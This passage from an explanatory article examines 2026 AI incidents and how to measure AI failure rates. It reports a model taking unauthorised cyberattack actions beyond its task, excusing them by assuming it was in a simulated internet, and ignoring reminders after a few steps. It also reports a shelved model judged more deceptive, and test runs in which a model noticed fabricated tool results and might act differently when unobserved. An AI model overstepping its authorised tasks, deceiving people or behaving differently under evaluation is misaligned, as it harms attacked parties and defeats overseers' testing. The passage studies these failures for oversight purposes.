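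Other parts are much less familiar. A human security tester might make excuses for attacking a real website, but would be unlikely to conclude that someone had built a replica of the entire internet. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards this explanation because much of their training does take place in simulations. Mythos 5's answers also changed abruptly for no reason that would apply to a person. Late in the incident, it almost never acknowledged real-world effects until it summarised its own work to save space, after which about 40% of its answers acknowledged them.

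Instructions also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time immediately after a reminder to stay within the task, but 40% of the time once it had taken three more steps. An employer would not expect the same reminder to a worker to lose half its effect so soon.

These cases give only limited support to the idea that people can predict AI by thinking of it as human. Someone who imagined an employee desperate to finish an impossible job might have predicted excuses and broken rules, but probably not the replica internet or the effect of the summary. The resemblance to human behaviour is also easier to see afterwards, as it was with emergent misalignment, and nobody appears to have used it to forecast the incidents.

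### A release that testing stopped

Testing can also prevent a surprise. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

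After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when other measurements looked good. The shelving is an example of a developer doing this. But because the model was never released, nobody can compare the test results with how it would have behaved in public use, so it is unclear whether the tests prevented serious harm or exaggerated the danger.

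Outside evaluators have also turned the summer's incidents into tests. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unauthorised attacks than with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In 89% of runs, the model stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Such tests can catch a repeat of a known failure, but the next surprise may come from a different situation. In an earlier evaluation, AISI found that Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously sabotage safety research, but warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. That result is compatible with the same model attacking a real company in a cybersecurity exercise.

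### Why case reports don't give a failure rate

The number of failures that become known depends on three things:

known failures = number of uses × failure rate × chance that a failure becomes known

Reports of failures are not enough to work out how often a system fails. Seven known failures could come from 700 uses with a failure rate of 1%, if every failure becomes known. They could also come from seven million uses with the same failure rate, if only one failure in 10,000 becomes known, or from seven million uses with a failure rate of one in a million, if every failure does.

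The failure rate in the 2026 incidents depends heavily on which runs or records are counted. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of 43 runs of AISI's challenge, or about one in five. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents it found involved six runs, or one in 23,500. Its wider search covered 481 million records of many kinds and found seven such runs in all, or about one in 69 million. None of these is the failure rate for ordinary use, where few people ask for a cyberattack and Anthropic's safeguards are on.

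AISI's figure is the most informative of the three because it comes from repeated runs of one task. But with only 43 runs, the true rate on that challenge could plausibly be from about 10% to 35%.

Failures that nobody has looked for also go unreported. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. GPT-4o's flattery was much harder to overlook because millions of people were reading it. Successes are even less likely to be reported. Developers have little reason to write about an uneventful update, and the public rarely hears about faults that testers fixed before release. The GPT-4o case alone doesn't show how much weight a tester's sense that something is "off" deserves, because nobody has published how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

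The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. This would make it harder for companies to report only some of their failures. To calculate a failure rate, they would also have to count the comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.
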